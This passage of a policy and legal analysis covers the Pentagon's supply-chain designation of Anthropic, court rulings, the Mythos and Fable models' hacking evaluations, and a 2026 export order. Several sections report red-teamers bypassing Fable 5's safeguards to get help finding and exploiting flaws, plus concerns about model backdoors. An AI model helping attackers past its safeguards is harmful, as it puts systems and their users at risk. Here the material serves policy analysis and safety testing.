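The two statutes also differ on secrecy. If the secretary limits disclosure of a section 3252 decision for security reasons, the statute appears to bar federal courts from reviewing the decision, although Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around the bar. The question mattered much less after the government filed its whole record on the public docket.

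Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March and sued in both courts on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, so it had to sue before it could read the findings against it.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the two social-media orders on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). On 27 August she entered final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

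Lin applied the *Mathews* balancing test to the due process question. She found that Anthropic had a protected interest under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, which applies when the government damages someone's reputation and also takes away a legal right, in this case the right to compete for federal work. She relied heavily on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in the appeal by Hesai, the Chinese lidar maker. That court had held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let the company respond before listing it, but the court left the listing in place.

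The risk of error was unusually easy to see. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, perhaps through "backdoors". Two Anthropic executives said in sworn declarations that the company can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, that a deployed model doesn't change by itself, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government offered no evidence against this. On 17 March Michael had told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from future updates.

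A letter to Anthropic asking how deployment worked would probably have exposed the mistake. However, no independent party had confirmed the company's account either. Lin accepted it because the government didn't dispute it. Courts normally accept uncontested evidence, but doing so doesn't validate a technical claim.

The government's main reply on due process was that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration within 30 days or go to court. Lin held that this was inadequate unless the government had a strong reason to act before hearing from Anthropic. The Pentagon decided when to install any new model, so it had time to hear from the company before a doctored update could do harm.

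She also ruled that Hegseth had exceeded his statutory power. Congress wrote section 3252 to address covert sabotage, and openly insisting on a contract term is nearly the opposite. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the internal record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees contained any discussion of alternatives. The Pentagon had an obvious one, which was to remove Claude through ordinary procurement. The government replied that this wouldn't deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Michael had not raised that concern in his memo. The Pentagon's regulations also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for his ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

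On the speech claim, Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public. Most of the evidence was the officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government reasonably pointed out that Amodei had written about AI safety for years without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused its terms. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin found that the history didn't support this. The same restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone recording a supply-chain concern, and officials first raised one after the dispute became public. On 4 March, two days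 after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here."

Lin set aside the designation and said she would bar agencies from enforcing the orders, but left them free to drop Claude by lawful means. The main claim Anthropic lost was that the president's order was ultra vires. Lin held that merely alleging a president exceeded his statutory authority doesn't make a constitutional claim, and that Anthropic had cited the procurement statutes only in passing. Most of her other statutory rulings rested on the APA. A company challenging an export control usually can't use the APA, so it would have to argue the ultra vires claim much better than Anthropic did.

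### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the section 4713 designation and was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. The judges acknowledged that Anthropic had raised "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during an active conflict.

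Anthropic could also ask the Pentagon to reconsider, and it did so on 17 April, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026). A review that takes about seven weeks while the designation stays in force is a weak substitute for a chance to reply before being designated.

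On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in military systems was a risk the statute covered. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the stated reasons came largely from an under secretary's memorandum, apparently the same one Lin had found thin.

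The majority also rejected the constitutional claims, holding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution. On speech, it concluded that he acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of what the company said, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) reports that, on procedure, the majority accepted that he could exclude the company immediately on urgent national-security grounds.

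The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. Section 4713 doesn't require the Pentagon to call its supplier an adversary, because the risk can come from "any person", and it covers manipulation of a product, which is broader than secret sabotage. It also has its own exception for urgent cases. But on the speech claims, which didn't depend on the choice of statute, the courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events.

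The government's best argument is that Anthropic could train a future model to refuse lawful military uses that the company had publicly called wrong. Anthropic already trains Claude to behave according to values the company chooses, and testers might miss such a change because they can't try every situation. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a military can't plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical tool.

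That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker one for an emergency designation. Every developer's model is a black box, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than the others. The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon allowing up to 180 days to remove Claude. Officials could fairly answer that removal takes time and each new installation makes it harder, so they had to stop new purchases at once. Even so, the same terms had been in place for two years, and waiting another 30 days for Anthropic's reply would probably have done little harm.

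Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Her disagreement centred on the act's definition of a supply-chain risk, which she evidently thought Anthropic didn't meet.

### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The petition was still pending in late November. Morse thought the court would probably grant the petition because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government had separately appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

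In early December 2026, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts under section 4713, but Lin's ruling had removed the section 3252 designation and the wider ban on Anthropic's dealings with other agencies and with contractors' private businesses. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted it with concerns about them.

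### How far the rulings apply to a capability claim

These two decisions are the closest to the problem of restricting an AI model on security grounds. Both courts had to decide how much process the government owed an American AI developer, and how far to trust officials' predictions about a technology that outsiders can't easily inspect. Lin's treatment of the backdoor claim is the most useful part. Officials made that specific technical claim without checking it with Anthropic, which knew the answer, and then abandoned it in court.

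But that statement was about what Anthropic could do to Claude. The Pentagon had no complaint about the model's abilities, which Hegseth described to Amodei in February as "exquisite capabilities". He objected that he couldn't rely on the supplier, and he would have objected equally to a much weaker model from the same company. So neither court had to decide how many tests an agency needs before it can call a model dangerous, or whether it must compare the model with others already on sale.

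The Pentagon was also acting as a customer. Lin accepted that it could choose its own suppliers, and the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to manage military purchasing in wartime. A government that stops a company from selling to other people can't rely on a buyer's freedom to choose. But it may have a better claim to urgency, because attackers could misuse a dangerous model against hospitals or banks while the company prepared its reply.

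Anthropic's due-process victory also depended on a public label. A private licensing letter doesn't officially brand a company an adversary, so the company might have to show that it lost property, as Ralls did. Retaliation would also be harder to prove. Hegseth and Trump announced their grievances on social media, whereas anyone arguing that the June order continued the quarrel must infer the motive from a letter that gave almost no reasons.

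## April to June 2026: the evidence about the Mythos and Fable models

The June order was about what Anthropic's newest models could do, not the Pentagon's existing distrust of the company as a supplier. The case for the order treated three separate claims as one: that the model underneath Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at hacking, that people can bypass the safeguards that keep Fable 5's customers from using that ability, and that the bypass gives an attacker more than other public models already do. By June, independent testers had largely confirmed the claim about ability, and Anthropic had conceded that its safeguards could fail. Hardly any public evidence supported the claim about added danger.

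### What Anthropic claimed in April

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools.

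It described three of the flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The model had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user account.

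Outsiders could check these three flaws because the software's maintainers had already fixed them. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document about the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. Until then, the details stay hidden from attackers, but outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is serious or trivial.

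Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model and its tests. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company had never done this before for a model it wasn't selling. The public could read the results, but only a few dozen organisations had the access needed to repeat the tests.

### The June system card

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a *System Card* (2026). Anthropic ran the hacking tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, to measure what the underlying model could do. The table gives the main results.

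| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average share of 16 attack steps reached | 78% | 69% | 40% | 34% |
| Firefox: attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% | not given |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw and could use it to write to memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% | not given |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced at the first attempt | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% | not given |

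ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Its steps range from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. In the Firefox test, the model must turn one of a set of known crashes into a working attack. In OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic's own test, the model searches about 830 entry points in open-source programs for flaws, without any description of them. In CyberGym, the model must trigger each of 1,507 known flaws from a general description.

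Mythos 5 was ten times as likely as Opus 4.8 to produce a working Firefox exploit, but less than six percentage points better at reproducing known flaws, so its lead was in turning a flaw into an attack. The Firefox figure should be discounted somewhat because Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox, which normally stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer.

Anthropic published no separate scores for Fable 5. Fable 5 has filters that pass suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic reasoned that it gives a hacker about as much help as Opus 4.8 does. On ExploitBench the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. But nobody in those runs was trying to get around the filters, so the result doesn't show how often they would catch someone who was.

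### What independent testers found

The best outside evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In April it tested Mythos Preview on expert-level challenges in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The model succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any of these challenges before April 2025.

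AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started inside the network, no defenders responded, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

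In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the gap between the two models precisely. If both had a true success rate of 45%, their scores would still differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons.

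AISI then tested early versions of Mythos 5, and Anthropic published its conclusions in the June system card. Mythos 5 again completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts but failed at Cooling Tower. It also failed to complete a new network with basic protections such as antivirus software, though it got as far as step 21 of 23, more consistently than any other model. AISI judged Mythos 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview, and better at attacking weakly defended networks than any public model it had tested.

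These tests rank at the top of the ladder of evidence. AISI used a stated method, repeated each task and ran competing models on the same tasks. It had to get access from Anthropic, but chose its own tests. The claim that Mythos 5 has unusual hacking ability is therefore validated, at least for attacks on small networks that nobody is actively defending.

The day before the June order, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, most of it about Mythos Preview. The review combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, into one scale. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (with a margin of error of 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Despite these wide margins, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better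 than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

It was less certain that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model for this work, and an older model with the same budget might also have found many of the flaws. The security startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program without a hint. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer said he saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

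Epoch AI still rejected the idea that Mythos was just hype. It expected wide access to these abilities to force companies to fix flaws much faster or suffer many more successful attacks. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, urged governments to treat Mythos as an urgent national security risk. Officials who worried about the underlying model in June had good reasons.

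### How well the safeguards held

Customers could use Fable 5's full ability only by bypassing its safeguards. AISI tested the final version of the safeguards before the launch, and within a few hours its researchers got the model to answer single questions about attacking computers, including how to find and exploit flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI cautioned that these results were interim and that the time it had needed did not measure how strong the safeguards were compared with other models'.

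Anthropic published these findings in the system card on 9 June, three days before the order. So neither side really disputed that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which a single demonstration is enough to prove.

Most of the repeated tests favoured Anthropic. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past safeguards on Opus 4.8 that were nearly identical to Fable 5's. They succeeded on two of the simpler tasks, but nobody found a universal bypass, one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Anthropic also built an automated attacker, which got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7.

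The contests were a weaker test than a determined attack would be, as Anthropic acknowledged, because participants couldn't automate their attempts. One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw despite safeguards like Fable's, though adapting its approach to the launch version took five days. Two other firms, 10a Labs and ALICE, completed none of the tasks they tried.

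Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. The safeguards fell well short of that for single questions but did better on long tasks, which Anthropic considered the main route to widespread abuse.

Anthropic reported that CAISI, the US government's testing laboratory, also praised the safeguards, but the company gave no task list, number of attempts or success rate. This public evidence is therefore only one side's account of a favourable opinion.

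### Two accounts of Amazon's bypass

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally took the findings about the bypass to the treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the national cyber director, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*.

David Sacks, by then no longer White House AI adviser, gave the administration's side on 13 June. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

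In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and said the flaws it described were minor and already known.

The statement didn't mention that Fable 5 had written exploit code in one case, which Anthropic disclosed only on 30 June. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the code seems to have been what alarmed the White House. The omission doesn't refute Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same, because the company's later comparison also covered the code. But someone who read only the first statement would have thought that Fable 5 had just found bugs.

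Anthropic also said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a worrying bypass that led to a harmful result. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's findings, which included several steps of what AISI called malicious activity. Anthropic may have meant that AISI got nothing beyond what other models offer, but the system card contains no comparison that would show this.

The two sides mostly disagreed about how serious the finding was. An administration source told Axios that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic may have refused for the reason it gave, that the bypass was trivial. The government may still have been right that a company facing such a report should pause access before disputing the finding.

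### What security specialists said

Katie Moussouris, the security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, concluded that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work. She told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" and that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that an administration source dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", a label that doesn't address her technical points.

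Kahn (2026) noted in Fortune that an attacker could use the same help to find weaknesses. Finding a flaw is the first step both in fixing it and in exploiting it, so a filter can't easily distinguish a defender from an attacker. Moussouris thought the value to defenders outweighed this risk. She also wrote that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the bypass, and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. She was partly right. Anthropic's new filter interrupts more harmless programming work, but it blocks the technique almost every time.

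On 14 June Stamos sent the commerce secretary and the national cyber director an open letter asking them to lift the order. More than 40 people had signed it by that evening and nearly 150 by 16 June, including some from Adobe, Google, Nvidia, Sophos and Zoom. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese developers kept improving theirs. Defense One (2026) reports that they also wanted the government to make AI policy through a democratic rule-making process and to give companies time to fix problems before punishing them.

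The letter called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media. It said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and the Chinese model Kimi could all do the kind of code review described in Amazon's report. The claim about code review is consistent with Anthropic's tests, but the broader claim that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" goes too far, given the results on ExploitBench and AISI's networks. Stamos himself told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack.

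Many of the signatories use these models for their work, so they had a practical interest in getting Fable 5 back. They also know better than most officials what the existing tools can do. But their signatures are not test results, and most of them had presumably not seen Amazon's report.

### Did the bypass add anything?

The answer depends on the bypass. For the tasks in Amazon's report, the only published evidence is Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, which no independent party has publicly confirmed. The result is plausible because Amazon's researchers mostly got Fable 5 to find flaws, the task where the Mythos models' lead is smallest.

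An administration official told Axios that the government didn't see other models as security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. That is a reasonable view of the underlying model, but it doesn't show that Amazon's bypass gave anyone access to Mythos-level abilities. Stamos said Amazon wasn't claiming that it could have Fable 5 search a whole operating system and find every flaw. Without a test on harder tasks, the government's claim that the bypass unlocked a cyber weapon is unsupported.

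AISI's bypass is stronger evidence for the government's concern than Amazon's, because it produced help with exploitation and sometimes with several steps of an attack. But AISI did not publish whether GPT-5.5 would have given the same help. A comparison on the same attack tasks could have settled this. If Fable 5 had done much better than the best public models, the government would have had a strong case.

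Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that perfect resistance is unattainable, and warns that a government that insists on it may end up with no useful advanced models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports government power to block dangerous models, but criticises this decision because it was made without formal tests or agreed thresholds.

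### Admissions and legal thresholds

People usually believe a company that says something damaging about its own product, and the government had many such statements from Anthropic. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that Mythos-level abilities were valuable to many adversaries and that it expected them to try to get past its safeguards. Its concession that the safeguards could fail is credible because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. Its claims about hacking ability deserve more suspicion because they are better for business, though AISI's tests support many of them.

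A legal threshold has to work for every developer, including those that would rather not disclose what their models can do. Suppose the law required a licence for any model that writes working exploits in more than half of its developer's own tests. One company runs 250 attempts with the safeguards off and reports 88%. Another has an equally capable model but tests it on harder targets with less computing time, and reports 30%. Only the more thorough company would need a licence, so it would probably test less thoroughly the next year.

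The models AISI tested were still improving at the largest computing budget it tried, so a tester can lower a score just by using a smaller budget. Scores can also go out of date quickly. Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview had twice the earlier version's success rate on The Last Ones.

A developer's own categories don't solve the problem either. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model it had evaluated, but placed it in the lower of its two risk tiers because large attacks would still need human help. A regulator might restrict the model based on the description or leave it alone based on the tier.

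An admission is more useful as a reason for the government to run its own tests, which the government can do quickly. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly tested its hacking ability and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before the release of the model's weights, planned for 27 July.

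## 12 June to 1 July 2026: the export order and its withdrawal

Two people close to Anthropic said the government knew about Fable 5 before its launch. One told Axios that the company had notified officials several times about the 9 June launch and that they didn't object. The other told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If the second account is right, the government reversed its own approval within three days.

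Officials already distrusted Anthropic over who was getting the earlier Mythos model. Some weeks before the launch, the company gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive it, many of them abroad, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Press reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's bypass may have triggered controls that some officials already wanted.

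On 11 June Amazon's Andy Jassy mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also stressed, by Herrera and Nolan's account, that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's.

### 12 June by the hour

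Most of the times below come from Axios and from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, without success | An administration official |
| 1 p.m. | Officials call Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take down both models | An Anthropic source |
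| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios |

The two sides disagree about what happened that morning. A source familiar with Anthropic said the government had not previously told the company of any national security threat, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Both accounts could be true if officials spent the morning asking for a pause without mentioning a national security threat. On either account, officials gave only spoken warnings before the letter.

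The accounts of the 90-minute demand also differ. Axios' source described an order to take the models down, while Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic could either fix the bypass or remove the models. This mattered little in practice, because fixing the bypass meant training and testing a new filter, which nobody could have done by 2:30 that afternoon.

### What the letter required

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent a letter. The department didn't publish the letter, so the public couldn't read its wording until Bloomberg published a leaked copy on 16 June.

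Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the full sentence. Under the EAR, "foreign person" includes organisations not incorporated in the United States but excludes permanent US residents. Green-card holders could therefore have kept using the models in the United States, although Anthropic described the ban as covering all foreign nationals. Read literally, the order also prevented American citizens from using the models abroad, because it covered every foreign destination.

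The requirement took effect immediately. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's ordinary online system, and the order would stay in force until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick warned that violations would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

He cited section 4817, on emerging technology, and section 744.22, on military intelligence. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used section 4817. The expert presumably meant for interim controls imposed by letter, since BIS had already relied on that section in published rules.

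Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, but Reuters reported that he acted because foreign military intelligence might use the models. Both descriptions are fair, because Lutnick stated the risk that section 744.22 requires but gave no facts to support it. Neither news agency reported any mention of the bypass in the letter. Lutnick also didn't explain why a danger from the armed forces of a few countries required a licence for users in Canada or Britain. Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, according to Axios, so the order mainly added restrictions on allies and on foreigners living in the United States.

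### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic could have blocked users by location fairly easily, but that would not have separated a Canadian in Seattle from an American in Seattle. It could have asked users to declare their citizenship, but some would have lied, and Anthropic risked prosecution if it gave them access. Checking passports would have been more reliable but slower, and the order took effect at once.

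Anthropic's explanation, that it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, is a good one for the first night, though no independent party has confirmed it. It's weaker for the full 18 days of the order. Only a small number of vetted organisations had received Mythos 5, and some could probably have limited it to American staff within days, as defence contractors do with other controlled technology. Anthropic might also have reopened Fable 5 gradually to people who proved their citizenship, but it may have expected the dispute to end before such a system was ready. It had little reason to look for a narrower solution on the first evening, because officials had been asking it to take both models down completely.

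### Customers and foreign staff

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is probably the number who could have used it rather than the number who did, since it had been available for only three days. All of Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers could go back to the models they had used the week before.

The best-documented customer complaint is from Legion LegalTech, the legal software company that sued the government. Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access* reports that the company's developers in Canada lost access at once, which disrupted its business. MLex reports that Legion called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform". That is a strong claim about a three-day-old product, though a small software team could have moved its work to a better model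 in that time.

The order created a compliance problem for other businesses. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish AI users' nationality. A company with engineers on temporary visas might have to give them a weaker model than it gave their colleagues.

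Anthropic's foreign employees were in that position for two weeks. Many needed the models for their work, according to Axios. Unlike outside customers, they could not switch to another supplier, because they were developing the system themselves. Neither Anthropic nor the government published the number of employees affected or an estimate of the work lost.

### Different reasons, different remedies

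Officials gave several reasons for the order, and each implied a different way to end it. In the calls on 12 June they objected to the bypass, which Anthropic could fix. The letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, which Anthropic might have reduced by screening customers more carefully. That night an administration official gave a third reason, reported in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks, which left Anthropic with little to do except wait.

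These reasons are compatible, because a bypass would make Fable 5 more useful to a foreign spy, who would be more dangerous while government computers remained vulnerable.

Anthropic was able to argue its case quickly. Its senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day, three days after the order, with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, taking part. By comparison, American medical device law allows up to ten days for a hearing after an emergency order. But these meetings were negotiations with the officials who wanted the restriction, and Anthropic had no written findings to answer. The talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint framework for judging future bypasses, according to Herrera and Nolan.

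### The exemption of 26 June

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress" and that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The exemption covered whole organisations, so they did not have to check each user's nationality.

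Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown. Everyone else remained under the order, and nothing changed for Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks" but didn't describe its results or identify the safeguards that had satisfied him. He also wrote, without giving details, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases.

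### The withdrawal of 30 June

Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes his letter from a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks proactively and address them;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

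Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The order applied to two products, but it led to commitments covering models that Anthropic had not yet built. The reported terms are also vague, and neither side published a test for whether Anthropic had cooperated enough, so Lutnick could largely decide that himself.

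Anthropic published a longer list of promises the same day, some continuing earlier work and others new. It said it would give government evaluators earlier access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and would assign technical staff to help with the testing. It would tell officials about serious bypasses of its safeguards and show them its threat reports before publication. It also promised computing power for government research and help in developing a voluntary industry standard. The computing power and the dedicated staff go beyond the three terms that Reuters reported from Lutnick's letter.

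Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, though customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services may have had to wait longer. When Anthropic announced the order's withdrawal on 30 June, it was still coordinating with the government on giving its other domestic and international partners access to Mythos 5, so the government kept some informal influence over who got the model after the licence requirement ended.

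### No published finding for either decision

The government published no test or finding to justify either the restriction or its removal. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) also argues that the settlement left no standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. Lutnick's public explanation was vague. He said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

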